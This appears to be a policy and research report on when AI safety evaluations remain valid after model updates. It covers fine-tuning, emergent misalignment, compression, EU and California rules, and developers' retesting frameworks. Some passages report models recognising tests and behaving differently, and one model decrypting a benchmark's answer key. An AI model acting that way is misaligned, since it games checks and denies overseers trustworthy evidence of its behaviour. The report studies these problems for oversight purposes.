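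A targeted gain can also shrink in the next version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, reducing undesirable answers by 65% to 80%. GPT-5.1 Instant then did slightly worse than the October version on OpenAI's mental health tests, though still better than the August version. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on its predecessor on the same tests (OpenAI).

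A model's name does not always identify the version tested. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) examined whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. During the study, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro offered through its developer service. The three versions, released between March and June 2025, gave clearly different results. In the physical violence category, the last version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

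Records of real use are harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 14,420 health conversations in four countries and finds only a weak relation between the model version and the safety of the advice. GPT-5.2 was an exception in India and Nigeria but not in Brazil or Pakistan. Later conversations used newer models, so the questions may have changed along with the model.

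### When training changes what a test measures

A new version's safety score can fall even when the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor. Google's Gemini 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, so the company trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), acknowledges that this change can affect automated safety scores. Staff who read the flagged answers judged nearly all the losses to be false alarms or not egregious. Google was assessing its own product, but the lower score could not be interpreted without reading the answers.

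The same difficulty affects a larger comparison. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on 726 hostile prompts and had people rate the answers for harm. The attack success rate rose from between 4% and 7% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5, and from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both successors also refused less often, and raters have more to object to in an answer than in a refusal. The summary of the results gives increases of only 8% and 10%, which do not match these rates. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the scores rose than of the size of the increase.

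A test can also become too easy to pass if training makes a model better at recognising tests. Researchers usually detect this awareness by looking for remarks about a test in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Some stages of post-training increase a model's awareness of being tested, while others reduce it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises research on OLMo-3, a model whose intermediate checkpoints are public. The model almost never remarked on being tested at any point in pre-training. Such remarks became more common when it was trained on example answers, less common when it was trained to prefer some answers to others, and more common again with reinforcement learning on problems whose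 answers a program can check. Extending the reinforcement learning alone roughly doubled them. Training a model to be better at mathematics might therefore also change how it behaves in a safety test.

It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In one set of experiments, this awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test, but other studies have produced conflicting results. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, and also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's (OpenAI, September 2026).

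In rare cases, a model can find a test's answers instead of solving its questions. While answering 1,266 difficult research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 twice identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key, and it tried to do so 16 other times. The two correct answers it got this way are not evidence of research skill.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model for one task, such as answering questions about insurance. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this can weaken the model's safety training, so that it may stop refusing dangerous requests, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits them with the finding, and later experiments have repeated it many times.

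*SafeGene* (2026) covers five families of models, each fine-tuned for four ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning often raised attack success rates, which then averaged about 40% across three safety tests. Adding a small set of parameters meant to restore safety worked only partly, lowering the average to 28.4%.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is unrelated to anything dangerous. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics problems. Both became substantially worse at refusing harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. An impact analysis that compared the topic of the new data with the topics of the safety tests would have found no connection.

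Fine-tuning may suppress a model's refusals while leaving intact its ability to detect harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports this in models that process speech. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for text models, arguing that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition into a refusal. That would explain why developers can often restore refusals fairly easily. It also means that a test of whether a model recognises harmful requests could give the same result before and after an update that stopped it from refusing them.

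The size of the effect is hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that the conclusion can depend on the choice of benchmark and automated judge. Some fine-tuned models produce incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. A passing result for one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about another that a customer trains in nearly the same way.

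### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that others have since extended the result to different models and data, including bad medical advice. If the effect were common, a small flaw in one set of training examples could invalidate safety results of every kind.

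*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) later found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. Those two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each have over 200 billion parameters. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, so the result gives little reassurance to companies whose models are larger still.

The models learned their narrow task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping the training early usually prevented the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Customers who fine-tune through a company's service may not have access to intermediate checkpoints, but they could train in smaller steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A developer who tests several checkpoints during training could notice when an old safety result no longer holds.

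Some of the reported effects may come from how researchers ran the experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for identical answers change substantially when the judge or the pass mark changes. It proposes comparing each harmful fine-tuning with a matched harmless one, to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

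Reducing a model's misbehaviour can make what remains harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three methods developers use to prevent emergent misalignment all reduced it, but some misbehaviour survived and appeared only in response to certain cues in the prompt, including harmless ones. Repeating the original test could then wrongly suggest that the developer had solved the problem, because the test questions did not contain those cues.

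### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantization, stores each parameter with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Because the model gets no new training, this seems to be the change most likely to leave existing safety evidence valid.

The findings are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of compression after training. One found that heavy compression made models more vulnerable to attack, while moderate compression might make them more resistant. Another found that larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods than smaller ones. Safety tends to get worse when developers combine compression with further training.

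Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the damage compression does to safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which compressed models lost safety behaviour while still predicting text about as well as before. In another experiment, models trained to forget sensitive information recovered up to 83% of it after compression. Some weaknesses appeared only in the 4-bit version, so safety tests on the full model would have missed them.

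Compression can also help restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the compression step to do this, and reports that it takes under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. The outcome seems to depend on the method and the model, so a good result for one compressed version does not necessarily hold for another.

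### Predicting which results a change will alter

All these experiments find differences by testing both versions. But reusing safety evidence saves work only if a developer can tell which tests to skip before running them, as an aircraft engineer can when a change stays within one partition.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small open models, looking for signs that could predict which questions a new model would get wrong after its predecessor had answered them correctly. Each update raised average accuracy but introduced some of these errors. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models in the five main updates each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors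 each failed between 10 and 17 of those.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict these losses from how confident each model was and how much the two versions disagreed. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while disagreement was often more useful for programming and harder mathematics. On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked a broken answer above an intact one 82% to 85% of the time if they knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the figure was 59% to 63%, not far above chance.

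These tests measured ability rather than safety, and the models were small. But Sheng and Lu had an easier task than a developer does, because they could run both versions on each question before making a prediction. A developer deciding which tests to skip has to predict without running the new version on them.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers some help with that. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before a narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from the recordings how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. At least for that kind of training, the pattern of damage depends partly on features of the model that a developer can measure in advance.

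Other researchers use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait such as malice. According to *Concept Influence*, Chen and colleagues used them in 2025 to identify training data that would give a model a particular trait. To be useful over many updates, the vectors would have to correspond to the same traits in each version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training remained largely effective at steering the finished model. The vectors were unusually stable, but the result covers only four traits, and a developer would have to know which trait to look for.

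Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a model's behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for comparing two checkpoints. It takes a prompt to which they respond differently, measures how the two responses differ in the older checkpoint's internal activity, and searches the training data for examples that push in the same direction. This can help a developer repair a fault, but only after someone has found a prompt that reveals it.

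*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores how much each training example is likely to weaken safety. A developer could use these scores to remove risky examples or to decide that an update needs more testing. Even if every example scored low, the developer would not know which old test results remain valid, because the scores estimate the effect on safety in general, not on each test.

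These methods can warn a developer about a known trait or kind of failure, but none yet gives any reason to believe that a training change leaves everything else unaffected.

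## European Union rules on changed models and reused assessments

The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of certain regulated products. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check it against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

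The definition is in Article 3(23), which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the project support or input. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either:

- affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
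- alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A yearly retraining by engineers may not fit that description, but it could still avoid reassessment under the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

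The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan before a maker can use it. Under the AI Act, most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Only biometric systems on that list may need a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. A company selling hiring software can therefore write its own change plan and judge whether it is adequate.

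CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor later replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, which significantly changes the software's accuracy. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it, so the vendor has a reason to define that assessment broadly. A vendor that assesses its own product has no reviewer to object to this, as an FDA reviewer can when a plan covers too much.

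A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. In a further CERRE example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to watch for deterioration on the ward. The ward system uses the first system's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an agreed plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients it would have caught before. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, but the old evidence about the ward system no longer describes how it performs in this hospital.

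Under the European Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, a manufacturer doing a new conformity assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. The manufacturer still has to work out which aspects are unaffected.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It rewrote paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change paragraph 4. If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its provider has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly.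 Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A company with an older system has a reason not to change its design, even where an update would make it safer. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### The Code of Practice and the assessments it lets providers keep

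A general-purpose model has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to highly capable models. A voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do this. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as signing only the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned.

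The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies four systemic risks that all signatories must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

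Measure 1.2 requires this full process but does not require signatories to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For example, a provider might test a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens and later replace the filter that screens users' questions. The provider can reasonably reuse the results of the knowledge test because the model's parameters have not changed, but it has to repeat any test of how well the filter blocks dangerous questions.

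If the provider retrains the model instead, Measure 1.2 helps much less. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but includes no method for showing that an old result still holds after training. The provider makes that judgement and must record its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it chooses and justifies, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests can reveal that an old assessment has become unreliable if they measure what has changed.

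### When a Model Report needs updating

In the Model Report, the signatory must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list resembles the statement of restrictions that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted for every mission-critical device. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Four of the measure's five examples closely match the ways a change invalidated the evidence for the infusion pump.

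| What goes wrong with the evidence | Matching example in Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|
| It describes an earlier version of the product | The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer |
| An assumption becomes false | One of the conditions listed in the report occurs |
| The use or setting changes | People use the model differently, or companies build it into different systems |
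| A test no longer measures what it used to | New developments undermine the link between test results and behaviour outside the test, or much better tests become available |

The fifth example is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. A provider may therefore have to reopen its own report because of an incident involving a competitor's model.

A provider normally has to update its report within a reasonable time. If it has deliberately changed the model and intends to release the change, it must complete the full risk process and update the report before the change reaches the market. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to update its safety assessment before delivering aircraft with the expanded version of MCAS, provided it accepted that the change was material.

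That condition leaves a good deal to the provider. A company that considers an update immaterial, as Boeing did with MCAS, has no duty under this part of Measure 7.6 to reassess the model first. A separate deadline limits how long such a judgement can go unexamined. For its most capable models, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed,
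- the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. That is about four weeks, or roughly half the time between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A provider releasing models at that pace could test each version afresh if it finalised the version early enough, but would have little time left to repair a problem and test again.

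### When a changed model counts as the same model

Measure 1.2 covers previous assessments of "the model", so it matters whether an update produces a new model. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run and includes the provider's later development of it. A provider that post-trains the same base model six times may therefore still have one model, with one set of previous assessments to draw on. If it starts a new large pre-training run, it has a new model.

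The guidelines apply a different test when another company makes the change. As a rough indication, that company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

Computing power is easy to measure, and the threshold spares small companies from duties meant for large developers. But computing power is a poor indicator of whether old safety results still apply, since fine-tuning on a modest set of harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. Two versions that share a pre-training run can also differ in what a safety test measures. The guidelines determine who is responsible for a model, but the provider must still show under Measure 1.2 that each old result remains appropriate.

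### Comparing a model with a safe reference

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a signatory rely on a comparison between two models, which may also be two versions of the same one. The older of the two would usually be the "safe reference model". To qualify with regard to a particular risk, it must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
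2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the signatory needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition largely prevents a company from using a competitor's closed model as its reference. The signatory then has to show that the other model is "similarly safe or safer":

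1. After identifying the risks, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which harm could occur.
2. On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state of the art, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

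A lower score counts as safer because these benchmarks are meant to detect dangerous abilities. The signatory must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. This comparison is a kind of non-inferiority test, but the Code does not specify a numerical margin, a sample size or an error rate.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its provider does not need to have independent external evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access afterwards. The provider also does not need to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider may also skip the six-monthly updates.

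Most of these reliefs reduce outside scrutiny. The provider still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the AI Office in the Model Report. Reducing outside scrutiny saves time and money, but it removes external evaluators when the provider has relied on its own judgement that two models are alike. Those evaluators might have noticed a difference the provider did not know about.

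### An update with and without a new tool

Suppose a provider has fully assessed version 1.0 of a model. It then post-trains the model to write clearer answers to customers and calls the result version 1.1. Both versions score 60% on short tests of hacking skill and 45% on tests of dangerous biology. The provider next considers releasing version 1.1 with a tool that lets the model run programs on computers connected to the internet.

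| Condition, applied to the risk of cyberattacks | Version 1.1 | Version 1.1 with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for harm to occur | Probably met | Not met: the model could now carry out an attack as well as explain one |
| Scores no higher than the reference | Met | Unknown until the provider repeats the tests with the tool |
| No known difference that could raise the risk | Depends on what the provider has checked | Not met: the tool is a known difference |

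The provider cannot rely on the old scores to assess the version with the tool. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, including its tools. Measure 7.6 also lists access to additional tools as a possible material change. The provider should therefore carry out the full risk process for cyberattacks, with external evaluators, and update its report before releasing the tool. It may be able to keep the comparison for another risk if the tool does not affect that risk. For biology, it would have to consider whether the model could now run protein-design software.

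Even for version 1.1 without the tool, which looks like the easy case, the equal scores cover only part of what matters. Tests of hacking skill measure what a model can do and give little evidence of whether it will refuse a criminal's request. If the new training weakened those refusals, version 1.1 would be more dangerous than version 1.0 even though its skill was the same. The third condition includes tendencies and safeguards, but it mentions only *known* differences and reasonable grounds for concern, and a provider that never repeated its refusal tests would not know of any difference.

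A strict regulator could answer that published experiments on fine-tuning already give reasonable grounds for concern after any post-training. The provider would then have to repeat its tests of refusals and other tendencies before claiming that version 1.1 is similarly safe. Light benchmarks would be enough only to compare abilities. The Code supports this reading but does not state it explicitly.

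### Whether a chain of comparisons can drift

If each version can serve as the reference for the next, small increases in risk could add up, as small losses do in bio-creep. If the provider treats an increase of one percentage point on the hacking test as negligible, the fifth update could score 65%. Always comparing against version 1.0 would limit every version to 61%.

The Code does not expressly forbid such a chain. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk process, so whether a chain is allowed depends on whether a similarly safe model has done so. The better reading is that it has not if its provider used the reliefs. When such a model loses its status, the provider must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts of the full systemic risk assessment", which implies that some parts were missing. On this reading, a version that skipped external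 evaluation could not be a reference for the next one.

A provider could argue the opposite from Appendix 3.5, which requires external evaluation "unless" the model is similarly safe. On this reading, the exemption is part of the process, so a model that uses it has completed the process. The AI Office could settle this by stating that every comparison must go back to a model with no exemptions for the risk in question.

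Even under the stricter reading, Measure 1.2 lets changes accumulate without new external evaluations. Version 1.3 might go through the full process but keep version 1.0's external evaluations as "still appropriate". It would then qualify as a reference itself, although external evaluators had last tested a version three updates earlier. The Code requires a justification for each reuse, but it doesn't limit how old a reused result may be or how many updates it may cover, and it doesn't require anyone to assess the combined differences since the original test.

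Because references apply to one risk at a time, a provider might also compare a model's hacking skill with one older model and its persuasive skill with another. The new model could then have a combination of abilities that no assessed model had. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring signatories to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each individual risk.

### References from before the Code

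A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the full process, as long as its provider has sufficient knowledge of the model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The evidence for its safety may be largely that people have used it without a known disaster. For a widely used model, that is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare events and undetected misuse.

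This exemption matters less for the most capable new models, because a model that clearly outperforms everything from before July 2025 on dangerous skills cannot meet the benchmark condition with one of those older models as its reference. A cheaper model that only matches the older models' skills can meet it, and its provider could then avoid external evaluation even if no outsider had evaluated the reference model either. The FDA's 510(k) route produced a similar result with DePuy's hip implant, whose safety claim rested on a long line of earlier products.

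The exemption has no expiry date, but a model can lose its status as a reference. Suppose researchers find a way to get detailed help with a biological weapon from an older model that has been the reference for three newer ones. The provider has six months to find another suitable reference for each of them. Otherwise, it must treat those models as subject to all the Code's requirements and complete any it had skipped.

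A company that releases a new version every two months could keep all three models on sale for six months while their main comparison had no valid basis. Other rules may require the provider to act sooner. If the discovery gives it reason to think that the newer models are dangerous too, it must update their reports within a reasonable time. If it concludes that their risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures before continuing, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the models.

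### Use since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the rules are enforceable for new models from that year and for existing ones from 2027. There appears to be no public example yet of a provider relying on Appendix 2, or of the AI Office rejecting such a claim.

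The absence of examples is weak evidence of how often providers use the appendix. Providers send their justifications to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and they do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell when a provider has relied on a comparison, or which reference model it chose. The AI Office could publish anonymised examples, without revealing trade secrets, to show providers how large a difference it accepts as negligible.

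### California's rule on substantially modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also depends on how much a model has changed, but it mainly requires disclosure. Developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a change is big enough to require a report. They can set a high threshold, but the public can read what it is. The EU's Code gives more guidance on which changes matter and requires providers to reassess material ones before release, but it lets them share much of their reasoning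 only with the AI Office.

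## How AI developers decide what to retest

California's law leaves large developers to decide which changes count as substantial, and the most detailed public answers are in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one before any law required it. A framework lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and states when the company will test again. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that three early frameworks typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

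### Triggers based on computing power and time

The early frameworks relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency raises effective compute fourfold.

OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

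Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a two-stage process. Staff first compared a model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. They had to repeat that assessment if effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If a model reached neither limit, no further testing was required, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it.

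Comparing each model with the last fully assessed model gave some protection against gradual change. If every update raised effective compute by half, compute would reach 2.25 times that model's level after two updates, 3.4 times after three and 5.1 times after four. The fourth update would trigger a full assessment even though no single update came near the limit.

The six-month limit counted calendar time because Anthropic had no way to estimate how much fine-tuning had improved a model. The original limit was three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of policy changes that it finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were refining their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Longer intervals allow more thorough tests, but the company also relies on each set of results for longer.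 At the pace of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic could release three new models in six months.

Effective compute is a reasonable indicator of a model's capabilities but a poor indicator of what it will refuse to do. Fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened two small models' refusals, though it would have increased their effective compute by far less than fourfold.

### Triggers based on judgement

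Anthropic dropped both numerical triggers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model on public release up to a chosen date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model if:

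- it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, or
- it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. It then has 30 days.

The policy does not define "significantly more capable" with a number. Anthropic now compares a new model with all those it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and safety tests that it publishes with each release. The standard of comparison can therefore rise with every release, so a long series of modest gains might never trigger a separate analysis. Under the old rule, such gains counted cumulatively. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it must cover every public model, however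 small the latest gain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no fixed timetable of this kind. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI must reassess an existing model after a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if earlier reports on the model's abilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It must also assess an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements.

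The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | A report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
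| OpenAI | Each doubling of effective compute (2023 draft) | A new frontier model or much more capable agent, a deployment that old reports no longer fit, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | A new model's first external release, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

OpenAI's rule on deployment is the closest of these to a change impact analysis, because it depends on whether a particular report still describes the changed product. But the rule on incremental updates is circular, because OpenAI must test an update if it brings an unexpected gain, but can discover the gain only by testing. The practical solution is to run quick tests on every version and save slower ones for versions whose results look different. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing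 set of automated evaluations for frequent use, alongside slower investigations by experts.

Developers then use the quick tests to decide how much old evidence to keep, so these tests have to detect the changes that matter. All the later triggers for a public release also depend mainly on capability. A new version that is no more capable than the old one, but more willing to help a criminal, may not meet any of them. Developers test for such changes before a release, but their frameworks give them more freedom over which tests to run and what to do about a bad result.

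### What Anthropic reran for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) show how the company applied its rules to two successive models. Both compare the new model with its predecessor and with two stronger models. The stronger models in the July card were Fable 5, then the most capable Claude model available to the general public, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not made generally available. Those in the September card were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

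| Risk | Opus 5, July | Opus 5.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| New biological or chemical weapons | Below the threshold: similar scores to Mythos 5, but weaker on other evidence | Below the threshold: only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Automating AI research | Comparable to Mythos 5 and below the threshold | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 and below the threshold |
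| Cyberattacks | Stronger than Opus 4.8, weaker than Mythos 5 | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1 on every reported test |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Very low, partly because Fable 5's risk was very low | Low, as set out in the August Risk Report |
| Answering harmful requests | Comparable to Opus 4.8 | Broadly comparable to Opus 5, with some declines |

Anthropic carried over few test results. It ran new tests in every area in the table, and for Opus 5 it states that all results come from the final version, with safeguards, unless marked otherwise. This avoids testing one checkpoint and releasing another. Anthropic did reuse its judgement about how much risk a given level of ability creates.

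Repeating the tests on Opus 5.5 revealed declines that Anthropic would have missed if it had assumed that Opus 5's results still held. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards that protect the released product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and on influence operations. These declines occurred even though Opus 5.5 scored better than any predecessor on Anthropic's main alignment test.

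### Conclusions that rest on another model

Anthropic argued that Opus 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons because Mythos 5 was below that threshold and Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. The automated tests did not clearly show that Opus 5 was weaker, since it scored about as well as Mythos 5 and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger. According to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog review of the system card, Opus 5's weaknesses included unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer tasks.

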